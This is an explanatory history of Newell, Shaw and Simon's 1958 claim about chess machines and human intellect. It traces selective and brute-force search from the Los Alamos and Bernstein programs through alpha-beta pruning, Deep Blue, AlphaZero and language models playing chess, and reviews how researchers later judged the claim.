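# Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1958 claim that a chess machine would reach the core of human intellect

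## What did Newell, Shaw and Simon claim about chess in 1958?

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) suggest that whoever built a successful chess machine would have got to the heart of human intellect. People mostly remember that sentence from *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, a survey of the first chess programs published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in October 1958. Such a machine arrived in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but few people thought its builders had got to the heart of human intellect. Some now cite the case as proof that people change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The paper also contains an explicit exception to the claim, several predictions that could be tested against later machines, and a detailed argument about how a good chess program would have to work.

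Allen Newell and J. C. (Cliff) Shaw worked at the Rand Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Herbert Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where Newell also had a post. Newell and Simon later shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Before they returned to chess, the three had built the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs for theorems in symbolic logic. They were as interested in psychology as in engineering. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell worked steadily from the autumn of 1955 to understand the human mind through computer simulation, and the chess program was part of his early work toward that goal.

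Chess was an obvious choice because it already had a reputation as the height of intellect. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces that reputation to the eighteenth century. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton with a human player hidden inside, and its owners showed it to audiences for 84 years. Charles Babbage played it twice and later named chess as a good use for his Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer he never finished. Writers from Franklin to Goethe used the game as a metaphor for war, politics and romance. By the time journalists were calling the first electronic computers "giant brains", many people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. The mathematician Claude Shannon shared that view when he wrote the first article on programming a computer to play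 chess. He foresaw that if machines succeeded, people might narrow the meaning of "thinking" rather than accept that machines could think.

### The core claim and its exception

Newell, Shaw and Simon open by calling chess the intellectual game par excellence. They argue that it has no dice or cards to obscure the contest between two minds. Neither player can understand the game completely, but it can be analyzed well enough that each can hope to outthink the other. It had also supported professional players and some two hundred years of intensive study without being exhausted. They conclude that anyone who could devise a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

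People who retell this claim tend to leave out the words "would seem", which limit it to how the matter looks. In the next paragraph, Newell, Shaw and Simon explain how that appearance could be wrong. Someone might find a trick, a device that was to human chess "as the wheel to the human leg". It would be unlike people in its methods, extremely effective and possibly quite simple. Such a device could play excellent chess without adding to anyone's understanding of human thought. They say it would be worth discovering for its own sake, but that they see nothing of the kind in sight.

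Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed that a chess machine would reveal something about human intellect if it won by methods related to human ones. They expected it to use such methods because they knew of no other way to win. That expectation was based on the state of the art in 1958, and it could turn out false without affecting the distinction between humanlike methods (legs) and different methods that also work (wheels).

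Their later work clarifies what counts as a related method. In *Human Problem Solving*, a review of their theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell hold that a program explains human problem solving only to the extent that it finds solutions by the processes people use. They compare this to stage magic, where someone can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat without knowing how it got in. One of their rules for writing such programs bans processes that people are known to be incapable of, such as very rapid arithmetic. By that standard, a chess program's playing strength alone would not show that it explained human problem solving.

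### Minimax, the first candidate for a wheel

Newell, Shaw and Simon named one possible "wheel" already known in 1958, a method that might play chess well without resembling human thought. Understanding why they set it aside requires the framework from Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which nearly everyone after him used.

From any chess position, a player has a number of legal moves, the opponent has a number of replies to each, and so on. These possibilities form a game tree, with positions as nodes and moves as branches. The rules guarantee that every game ends, so every path through the tree ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A player who could see the whole tree would find chess easy. He would use a procedure called minimax, working backward from the ends and assuming at each node that the side to move picks whatever is best for itself.

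Newell and colleagues illustrate it with a position in which White has three moves and Black has two replies to each. After White's move 1, both replies lead to a draw. After move 2, both lead to a loss for White. After move 3, one reply gives White a win and the other a loss. Write a win for White as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Black will always choose the lower number, so the moves are worth:

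- move 1: the smaller of 0 and 0, which is 0
- move 2: the smaller of −1 and −1, which is −1
- move 3: the smaller of +1 and −1, which is −1

White takes the largest of these and plays move 1, which leads to a draw. White can't count on the win after move 3, because Black decides whether it happens and a competent Black will not allow it.

Applied to the full tree, minimax would play perfect chess from a few lines of instructions, using a method unlike human thought. Newell and colleagues say that minimax might have been the wheel of chess, and that the adventure would then have ended almost before it began. They rule this out because the tree is too large. Shannon had estimated that it contained about 10¹²⁰ continuations. A century contains fewer than 10¹⁶ microseconds, so a machine that examined one continuation every microsecond for a hundred years would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

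Shannon got around this by having the program look ahead a limited distance and score the positions it finds there with an evaluation function, a rule that assigns a number to a position without searching further. A simple one adds up the pieces at the values chess players have long used (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and gives some credit for mobility, the number of moves available. Minimax then carries these estimates back up the tree as if they were real results. The deeper the search, the less the crudeness of the estimates matters, and with unlimited depth the play would be perfect. Dismissing minimax as a complete solution therefore left open how well a truncated version might play on a fast enough machine. Newell, Shaw and Simon committed themselves most firmly on this question.

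### Why selectivity should beat speed

The claim about the core of human intellectual endeavor is hard to test because nobody had defined that core. Other statements in the 1958 paper are easier to check. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that any successful chess player, human or machine, will use heuristics "generically similar" to those of human players. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but is not guaranteed to. They expected the complexity of a successful program to approach that of a good player's thought. Of the two available ways to improve a program, they considered selectivity, the choice of which moves to examine at all, powerful and speed weak. Their other claims depend on this ranking, because a program that could succeed through speed would not need a chess player's rules of thumb.

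Newell, Shaw and Simon argued for their claim by comparing two existing programs. One was written in 1956 by a group at Los Alamos for a computer called MANIAC I, and they describe it as an almost perfect example of Shannon's scheme. It considered every legal move, followed every continuation for two moves by each side, scored the final positions on material and mobility, and chose by minimax. This is a search of four plies, where a ply is one move by one player. With about 30 legal moves a turn, four plies on a normal board produce 30⁴ continuations, or roughly 800,000. MANIAC I could not search that many in a reasonable time, so the group shrank the board to six squares by six and removed the bishops, which cut the number to about 160,000. The program then took about 12 minutes a move and played weakly, though it beat a beginner.

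Alex Bernstein, a programmer and chess player at IBM, kept the full board but limited the moves his program considered. The program had a set of routines, each of which listed plausible moves based on one feature of the game, such as king safety, development or the defense of one's own pieces. It ran the routines in order of importance and stopped once it had seven moves, then did the same at every position further down the tree. Searching seven moves at each of four plies gave 7⁴, or about 2,500, final positions, compared with 800,000 for a search of every legal move. The program still played tolerably while examining less than a three-hundredth of the tree, which suggested to Newell, Shaw and Simon that most of the moves it discarded on the basis of ordinary chess lore were the right ones to discard.

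The gap widens with depth. Searching two plies further multiplies the work by 900 if the program examines all 30 moves, and by 49 if it examines seven. Newell, Shaw and Simon also give a small artificial example, a tree with four branches at every node, which has 4¹⁰ positions, about a million, at the tenth level. A computer twice as fast can examine two million positions in the same time, but this adds only half a level. If the programmer instead finds a way to discard two of the four branches at each node, the program can search twenty levels instead of ten with the original million positions, because 2²⁰ equals 4¹⁰.

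The contrast is even greater with the figures for real chess. With 30 moves to consider at each position, doubling the machine's speed adds only about a fifth of a ply. A machine that can search 800,000 positions would reach four plies if it examined every move, but seven plies if it examined only seven moves at each position.

Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that this arithmetic leaves out the time a program spends choosing which moves to consider. Bernstein's program had about 7,000 instructions, compared with 600 for the Los Alamos program, and took 8 minutes per move. His computer was about five times as fast as MANIAC I, but his full board also gave about five times as many continuations as the small one, so the two differences roughly cancel. Picking good moves had therefore taken nearly as much time as it saved. Selection could also go badly wrong. In one game an enemy pawn attacked the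 program's bishop, which retreated one square, where a second pawn attacked it, and then a third. The program did not anticipate these attacks because none of its routines had listed the pawn moves as plausible. This did not much trouble Newell and his colleagues. They thought that one more routine would fix that particular oversight, and that programmers would gradually learn from many such repairs what makes a good selection.

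Newell, Shaw and Simon's best evidence came from human players. By the best estimates they had, a person considers well under a hundred positions before making a move, and good players would have beaten either program easily. This proves that strong chess is possible with very little search, but not that a fast machine has to play that way. Each doubling of speed adds only about a fifth of a ply, but the arithmetic doesn't limit the number of doublings, and thirty of them would add about six plies.

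Newell, Shaw and Simon brought the principle of selective search to chess from their earlier work on logic. Simon and Newell recall in the 1970 review that the Logic Theorist typically searched a tree of about 50 branches to find one of its harder proofs, where brute force would have meant examining a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. The program made almost no use of the computer's speed at arithmetic. Its success in that domain came entirely from selectivity, and Newell, Shaw and Simon saw proving theorems and playing chess as fundamentally the same problem.

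### The authors' own program

Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to build move selection into their chess program from the start. The program worked from a list of goals, including king safety, material balance, control of the center and development of pieces. At the start of each turn, a preliminary analysis chose the goals that suited the position and ranked them by priority. Each goal had its own move generator, a routine that supplied only moves serving that goal, so every move the program considered had a definite purpose. For example, the material goal would supply a move that rescued an attacked piece, and only the center goal would supply an early advance of the central pawns.

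A separate analysis then tested whether the move was safe. It followed the move's consequences until it reached a position that was "dead" for every goal on the list, meaning that nothing was about to change abruptly, as it would in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Alan Turing had used a similar stopping rule, limited mainly to captures, in a chess program he worked through by hand. The search depth therefore varied with the position, whereas the Los Alamos and Bernstein programs had a fixed depth of four plies.

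The program also gave each final position a separate value for each goal, rather than a single overall score. To compare two positions, it looked at the most important goal first and went on to the next only if they tied. If material ranked above development, no amount of good development could make up for a lost knight. Minimax worked on these lists of values just as it does on numbers. The program played the first acceptable move it found rather than looking for the best one, a way of deciding that Simon had elsewhere named "satisficing" and thought typical of people.

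Newell, Shaw and Simon give 2. P-Q4 (d4 in modern notation) as an example of a move that fails the test. Each side has begun by moving its king's pawn two squares, and White now considers doing the same with its queen's pawn. The center goal supplies this move because it puts a second pawn in the middle of the board. The analysis then finds a problem. Black can take the pawn and White's queen can take back, which leaves material level, but Black can then bring out a knight that attacks the queen. White has to spend a turn moving her again, so Black gains time in developing its pieces. The program therefore rejects the move, despite its value in the center, and goes on to the next candidate.

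In 1958 most of this was still a design. Newell, Shaw and Simon had coded two of the goals, and the program had yet to play a full game. Their case for selectivity therefore rested on arithmetic, Bernstein's results and studies of human players, with little evidence from their own program. The paper's 1963 reprint in Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's anthology *Computers and Thought* included the moves of a game that Simon won against the program.

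### The ten-year forecast

Simon and Newell made a much blunter statement about chess at about the same time, and it is easy to confuse with the core claim. In a banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics found of considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text early the next year as their joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces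 the passage.

Simon and Newell's forecast had a deadline of November 1967, which Deep Blue missed by thirty years. A machine could have fulfilled the forecast by any method, whether or not it played like a person. The core claim has no date and depends entirely on how the machine plays. The failure of the forecast therefore shows that Simon and Newell badly underestimated the difficulty of the game, but it does not settle whether they were wrong about what a victory would mean.

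Simon never took the forecast back. *Citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) is an email exchange about where it first appeared. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, wanted to cite it in a paper on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Simon gave him the reference and added that the four predictions had nothing to do with that test. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology", which was generous given the date, and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons.

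People sometimes credit the core claim to the wrong paper. Ensmenger twice quotes it as Simon's words from a 1973 article with the psychologist William Chase. The sentence had been in print since 1958, in a paper Simon wrote with Newell and Shaw, where the paragraph about the wheel directly follows it. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1988), a reprint of the 1973 article, begins with a more modest idea. Simon and Chase observe that genetics has model organisms, such as the fruit fly, and that psychology likewise needs standard tasks on which knowledge can build up. They write that chess had proved an excellent one.

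## How did machines come to beat the best players, and were the 1958 predictions right?

Most chess programmers of the 1960s agreed with Newell, Shaw and Simon that a program had to choose which moves to examine. The best known of these selective programs was Mac Hack Six, which Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues at MIT described in 1967. It beat most casual players, and it kept a table of positions it had already scored so that it didn't have to analyze them again. In a mid-1960s match, however, a selective program from Stanford lost to one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow that searched every legal move to a fixed depth.

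A selective program still won the first three American computer chess championships, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held from 1970 to 1972. Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, engineering students at Northwestern University, began the program, called Chess, in 1968, and David Slate, a physics student, joined them a year later. The early versions that won these championships gave every move a quick score, kept the best few and searched only those.

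In 1973 Slate and Atkin abandoned that program. Their own account, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, compares the last selective version, Chess 3.6, to a dinosaur on the verge of extinction. They had become deeply dissatisfied with how it picked moves, although rival programs did much the same, and a suggestion from Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern, led them to consider alternatives. They replaced it with Chess 4.0, which considered every legal move to a set depth, a method called full-width search that they described as "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

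Accounts of the change sometimes confuse versions of the program. Ensmenger credits Chess 4.0 with winning the first ACM championships, but its selective predecessors won them. ACM's 1973 news release, *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship*, lists Chess 4.0 as an entrant in that August's tournament, which it won. Full-width versions of the program won four more North American titles by 1979 and the 1977 world computer championship.

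Newell, Shaw and Simon also hoped in 1958 that programmers would repair a selective program one oversight at a time and learn from the repairs. By Chess 3.6, Slate and Atkin had been doing this for about four years. After a long series of small changes, the program still had most of its original faults, and its code had become so tangled that they had trouble finding the evaluation function.

A selective program can also lose games even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the moves it selects to examine include the right one 99 times out of 100. In about a third of 40-move games, it will leave out the right move at least once. That counts only the moves it plays, and it can also overlook an opponent's reply deeper in its search.

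### How alpha-beta made full-width search affordable

Alpha-beta pruning finds the minimax answer without looking at every position, by skipping branches that provably cannot change the result. In the earlier position, White has three moves and Black has two replies to each. The program looks at move 1 and finds that both replies lead to a draw, worth 0. The first reply to move 2 makes White lose, worth −1. Move 2 is therefore worse for White than move 1, whatever the second reply leads to, so the program skips that reply. If it looks at the losing reply to move 3 first, it can drop that move in the same way, and it reaches the same answer after examining four of the six end positions.

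The order matters. If the program had started with the reply to move 3 that lets White win, it would have had to look at the other one too. In the best case it always tries the best move first. For b moves at each position and an even depth of d plies, the number of end positions it must examine is then

b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1

With 30 moves and four plies, this comes to 900 + 900 − 1, or 1,799 positions, compared with 810,000 for the whole tree. The first 900 prove that White can get at least the minimax value, because they cover all 30 of Black's replies at both of Black's turns when White plays only its best moves. The other 900 prove that White can't get more, because they cover everything White might try when Black plays only its best replies. The two sets share one position, at the end of the line where both sides play their best.

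Bernstein's program discarded 23 of every 30 moves and examined about 2,500 end positions at the same depth of four plies. Ideal alpha-beta examines fewer positions and never discards a move that matters within that depth.

No program orders moves perfectly, because one that did would not need to search. The Chess 4 series improved its ordering with iterative deepening. It searched to one ply, then two, then three, and could begin each pass with the best move from the pass before. With ideal pruning, each pass takes about five and a half times as long as the one before (the square root of 30), so all the earlier passes together take less than a quarter of the time of the last one.

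Newell, Shaw and Simon's program already used a form of pruning related to alpha-beta. It looked only for an acceptable move, so it could drop a candidate as soon as it found a reply that made the move unacceptable. Ensmenger credits the three with inventing alpha-beta itself, but adds that several others, including the computer scientist John McCarthy, seem to have invented it at about the same time.

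Alpha-beta helps a selective program just as much as a full-width one. With a budget of 1,799 end positions, a program that considers seven moves per position would reach about seven plies, while full-width search reaches four. Selection had the same advantage without pruning, so the arithmetic of 1958 still held. But with pruning, full-width search went deep enough to catch many of the tactical threats that decide games between ordinary players, and programmers came to value that reliability above the extra depth. The team behind Cray Blitz, the world computer champion of 1983, switched to full-width search, as Slate and Atkin had. Their early program had discarded moves, but the time saved often didn't justify the risk, and they were able to stop doing so when they got a faster computer.

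### From faster computers to Deep Blue

Full-width programs improved with every new computer, even if nobody changed the code. Ensmenger argues that this helped them take over the field, because their programmers could show steady progress at each year's tournament. The basic method was also easy to program. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted the chess program Microchess into 1,024 bytes of memory.

The next step was to build computers that only played chess. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built one, Belle, at Bell Labs. It won the 1980 world computer championship by convincingly beating the program Chaos in a playoff, and many programmers took this as evidence that deeper search could make up for a lack of chess knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu began his own chess machine in 1985, as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that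 one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were a thousand times faster.

His second machine, Deep Thought, won the world computer championship in 1989 and lost both games of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That December it beat David Levy 4–0. Levy, a Scottish international master, had won a bet in 1978 by beating the Northwestern program. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell to continue the work and renamed the machine Deep Blue.

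In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give five main reasons for the 1997 machine's success. Two concern speed: a chip that could carry out a search by itself, and several levels of parallel processing. The others are search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

1. **Opening.** Deep Blue first consulted a book of about 4,000 positions that grandmasters had helped to prepare. A summary of 700,000 grandmaster games helped it choose among moves when the book had no answer.
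2. **Parallel search.** Thirty general-purpose processors worked through the upper part of the game tree and handed positions to 480 chess chips, 16 for each processor. The chips generated moves in hardware, searched the last few plies and scored the results.
3. **Extensions.** The basic search was full-width with alpha-beta. Deep Blue then went deeper along selected lines, such as those in which a player had only one good reply.
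4. **Evaluation.** The evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special types of position. The team used thousands of master games to set the weights, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped to tune them.
5. **Endgame.** Tables gave the exact result of any position with five or fewer pieces, and of many with six.

Deep Blue typically searched six to eight moves ahead for each side (12 to 16 plies), and 20 moves or more in some positions. Ensmenger's figure of 17 to 18 plies matches the search depth of a later program, Deep Fritz, which beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006.

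Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first that any computer had won against a reigning world champion at normal time limits, but Kasparov won three of the other five and drew two, for a 4–2 victory. The team then doubled the machine's speed. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Near the end of the first game of that match, a bug caused it to play a random legal move, which Kasparov took as a sign of superior intelligence.

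A rough calculation shows how much speed contributed. The Los Alamos program of 1956 examined 160,000 positions in 12 minutes, or about 220 a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, which is about 900,000 times as many, or nearly 20 doublings in 41 years. If every position has 30 legal moves, that increase allows a search about four plies deeper without pruning, since 30⁴ is 810,000. With ideal alpha-beta pruning it allows about eight more plies, because each ply then multiplies the work by only 5.5. The table gives the depth that each speed would allow in three minutes, under the same assumption about legal moves.

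| Speed | No pruning | Ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1956 | 3 plies | 6 plies |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 7 plies | 14 plies |

These figures ignore extensions, imperfect move ordering and the smaller Los Alamos board, but the last one still falls in the middle of Deep Blue's actual range. Neither speed nor pruning alone would have come close to that depth. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that doubling a computer's speed adds only about a fifth of a ply to a full-width search, but they didn't allow for 20 doublings, or for a pruning method that doubled the depth gained from each.

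### Networks that learned which moves to examine

Selective search returned in 2017, when the London company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero. It started with only the rules, played against itself, and used those games to train a neural network to estimate who was winning and which moves deserved attention. Its search spent most of its time on the moves the network rated highly, and the results trained the network to predict what a search would find. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, though by DeepMind's figures it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. Stockfish's developers later replaced their handwritten evaluation function with a neural network too.

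AlphaZero shows how much a program can gain from selecting moves well, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued. But nobody had to write its rules of thumb, whereas Slate and Atkin had tried to write such rules and failed.

Researchers have since looked for human chess ideas inside such networks. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reviews several studies that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and from Leela Chess Zero, an open program with a similar design. Leela's network, for instance, encodes the arrangement of the pieces, the legal moves and some of the tactics that could follow. This information is closer to what a chess player knows than anything in the Los Alamos program. Its presence doesn't prove that the network uses it as a person would, because researchers can sometimes recover a concept that has little effect on the choice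 of move.

Some networks play at grandmaster level without searching during a game. In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2682 for a network by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Another network, built like a language model but trained on chess, reached 2630, above roughly 90 percent of human grandmasters. Both estimates come from games against the chess engine Stockfish. The Ruoss network was trained on Stockfish's scores for a huge number of positions, and producing those scores took a great deal of search.

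### How well general language models play

Those networks can only play chess. General-purpose language models can do many other things, but the ones that Bhaskar and colleagues tested in 2026 were still well below grandmaster strength. The researchers had each model play 32 games against eight chess engines and estimated its rating on the scale of the chess site Lichess. They estimated Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730. At those ratings, Gemini would score less than 5 percent of the points against such a grandmaster.

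Language models have improved quickly at chess, but in *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest reasoning models of that year, including OpenAI's o3, mostly faced an engine set to ratings between 250 and 750, which is beginner level. In the same year, experimental general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. People also used such models for professional programming. A person that good at mathematics who took up chess seriously would soon play better than a beginner.

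Other comparisons suggest a loose connection between chess and general ability. *Game Arena* (2026) compared ten models from five leading companies as of February. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rating of 1325 on the project's internal scale and xAI's Grok 4 had 773, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 96 percent. The models differed mainly after the opening. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and less capable model than o3. The test conditions and scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but chess strength clearly hasn't risen in step with models' other abilities. The better reasoning models in *LLM CHESS* did tend to play better chess, so there is some connection.

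Bhaskar and colleagues also built their own system, Queen, by connecting a small general language model to Leela's chess network and training the combination to choose moves and explain them. It reached a rating of 2697, far above the much larger general models. Queen's strength depended on the chess network. At an earlier stage of training, the combination was rated 1782. When the researchers removed the network and gave the language model a written description of the board instead, it lost every game. Queen's explanations were less reliable than its moves. A GPT-5.6-Sol judge gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations.

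A machine can therefore have either chess skill or general ability without the other. Deep Blue and Leela beat nearly everyone at chess but can't do anything else, while models that can discuss almost any subject lose to players who are far from the world's best. General reasoning seems to help with chess, but a machine can become champion without it.

### Verdicts on the 1958 predictions

Newell, Shaw and Simon predicted that selectivity would be powerful and speed weak, which was wrong about Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion. Deep Blue needed both enormous speed and alpha-beta, and it used selection mainly to decide where to search further. AlphaZero later supported the prediction about selectivity by beating Stockfish while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions per second. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrongly expected programmers to write good selection rules by hand before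 computers became fast enough to do without them.

**Successful programs will use heuristics like those of human players.** This prediction was partly right. Deep Blue's evaluation function contained much human chess knowledge, which its builders considered one reason for its success. But its search, which examined 200 million positions a second, had little in common with how a person finds moves. The later networks are closer to human players because they can pick out promising moves without searching ahead and use some concepts that players would recognize, though they learned these from self-play or from the scores of other programs.

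**A successful program will be about as complex as a good player's thought.** Nobody can check this exactly, because nobody has measured the complexity of a good player's thought. Microchess played legal, sensible chess with very little code. Champion programs have needed more complexity. Deep Blue's evaluation function had 8,000 parts, and the Leela network in Queen has 240 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But much of Deep Blue's machinery served to speed up its search, and much of the networks' complexity is in parameters that no programmer wrote. The prediction holds only in the loose sense that the strongest programs are complicated.

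The 1958 paper was wrong to say that no simple, unhuman method of winning was in sight. It described depth-limited minimax, and Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program already used a form of pruning. Deep Blue's search combined the two on hardware that ran about 900,000 times as fast as the Los Alamos program.

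## Why did researchers stop treating chess as the core of intellect?

Much of the shift away from treating chess as the core of intellect came before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Simon had given chess a smaller role by 1973, and in 1991 a leading chess programmer told an AI conference that most of the work in his field was engineering rather than science. After the matches of 1996 and 1997, people who hadn't followed that argument had to decide whether the machine could think or whether chess took less thought than they had supposed.

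### What Simon and Newell said later

In 1973, Simon and Chase compared chess to the fruit fly. Geneticists study the fly because it breeds quickly and costs little to keep, without thinking that it is the core of life. Chess could likewise be a convenient way to study thinking even if many other tasks demand as much intellect. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had made the same comparison in about 1965, when he had to justify using his institute's computer for a chess match, but Ensmenger credits Simon with publishing it first.

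Kronrod meant that chess would help people build artificial intelligence, but Simon and Chase wanted to understand human players. Chess did more for psychology than for AI. Levinson, Hsu and colleagues pointed out in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991) that psychologists had evidence that human players search very few positions and judge them by patterns learned from experience, while the best programs of the time did nearly the opposite.

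In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) wrote that researchers had noticed by 1965 that the main AI programs all worked by heuristic search, and that some came to believe intelligence lay instead in large amounts of specific knowledge. Newell thought an intelligent system needed both search and knowledge. It has to search among possible solutions, which multiply as the search branches, and it has to search its own memory for knowledge to guide it. The memory search can be fast because the memory is organized for it.

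Chess lost more standing in another dispute, which Newell calls "power versus generality". Early AI programs had each performed one hard, well-defined task, such as playing chess or proving theorems. From the mid-1960s, critics objected that no program had the common sense for tasks that people find trivial, and researchers turned to small puzzles such as how a monkey might reach some bananas. Work on powerful programs continued with less attention. Newell says it had led to highly successful chess programs by 1975, and he credits good engineering and large-scale heuristic search, which examined a million positions a move. In 1958 he, Shaw and Simon had expected much more from choosing moves well than from searching on that scale.

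Simon moved in the same direction. In a 1992 survey of chess with the programmer Jonathan Schaeffer, he accepted that a player could do well by analyzing either a few lines deeply or a great many less deeply. When Deep Blue first played Kasparov, in 1996, Simon admitted to the *New York Times* that he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997), a message to an email discussion group, quotes the article. Simon didn't think the role of brute force made the achievement any smaller. In his view, Deep Blue combined brute force with selectivity much as people do, but in different proportions.

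After the 1997 match, Simon gave more of the credit to the machine's chess knowledge. In their half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), he and Toshinori Munakata, a computer scientist at Cleveland State University, estimate that, after pruning, Deep Blue had to consider an average of only four or five moves at each ply. If so, doubling its speed between the two matches would have let it look at most half a ply further, yet every grandmaster who watched saw a change in the quality of its play. They conclude that most of the improvement came from knowledge: a large opening book, better evaluation and, above all, an ability to weigh features differently in different kinds of position. A bishop, for instance, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than another. Human players have the same three kinds of knowledge.

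This is a reasonable account of how the 1997 machine differed from its predecessor, but it doesn't explain how the predecessor got so strong. That strength owed much to the earlier doublings of speed. Kasparov's play also affected the result. In the other half of the same article, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan calls him poorly prepared, and Kasparov lost the last game in 19 moves after a well-known opening mistake.

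Simon and Munakata also sort the tasks that machines perform into simple, moderately difficult and very difficult. They put playing chess against grandmasters toward the upper end of "moderately difficult", and say that computers remain far behind people in complex everyday surroundings. They don't mention the 1958 claim, but their ranking is hard to reconcile with it.

### Complaints from inside the field

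Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked AI in 1965 and mocked its chess programs, one of which had recently lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and the program Mac Hack, which beat him soundly. An AI newsletter celebrated with a headline saying that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Ensmenger, who tells the story, points out that Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player and that his defeat had nothing to do with his larger argument. His opponents evidently still thought that winning at chess was a good answer to a critic of AI.

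Twenty years later, the programs were beating grandmasters, and the criticism was coming from the people who wrote them. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) write that computer chess had fallen from a prominent position in AI research to a peripheral one. They complain that engineering was being treated as science and that effort was wasted on short-term gains, though they also saw signs of recovery.

Schaeffer repeated the charge at the 1991 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in a panel discussion that Levinson and colleagues published. He said that research using chess to test ideas about intelligence had turned into research on chess programs for their own sake. Faster programs won more games, so a programmer had little reason to work on a program that could learn instead of making a move generator 10 percent faster. After thirty years, Schaeffer said, nobody understood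 how search and knowledge interact or what errors they introduce.

The other panelists didn't all agree. Tony Marsland, also of the University of Alberta, thought that chess still posed good problems, such as how a program could derive sound rules from a perfect table of endgame results. He also wanted the rest of AI to copy computer chess's habit of competitive testing. Hsu reported that chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times, with little improvement and occasional harm, so he wanted programs to set the weights themselves from grandmaster games. David Wilkins of SRI International, whose contribution was titled "Chess Was Good for AI Research", recommended Go instead, or tournaments in which programs would learn the rules of a new game only at the start of the match.

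None of them was reacting to a defeat of the world champion. Schaeffer expected that existing methods would not beat the champion for a long time, and thought that even a computer a thousand times faster would face positions it couldn't understand. He was wrong about the match, which a computer won six years later, but his complaint about the science didn't depend on that forecast.

John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, was more optimistic about the machines but just as unhappy with the research. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), he thought it plausible that a program would beat the champion within ten years, but wrote that chess had fulfilled its promise as AI's fruit fly only to a small extent. Programmers treated it as a sport or a business, which gave them reasons to keep their improvements secret. The subject also embarrassed sponsors. One manager at the Pentagon's research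 agency agreed to support a student's thesis on chess tactics but asked the student not to acknowledge the money.

That May, McCarthy had run a small experiment, which he describes in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989). He took a position from a 1974 thesis by the chess programmer Hans Berliner in which White can win by walking the king around a group of pawns and capturing one from the far side. Berliner had used it to show that programs needed an overall strategy, since a five-ply search would only move the king toward the center. McCarthy gave the position to entrants in the 1989 world computer championship on the morning of his lecture. Every program solved it by brute force in 3 to 20 seconds, using tables of positions it had already examined.

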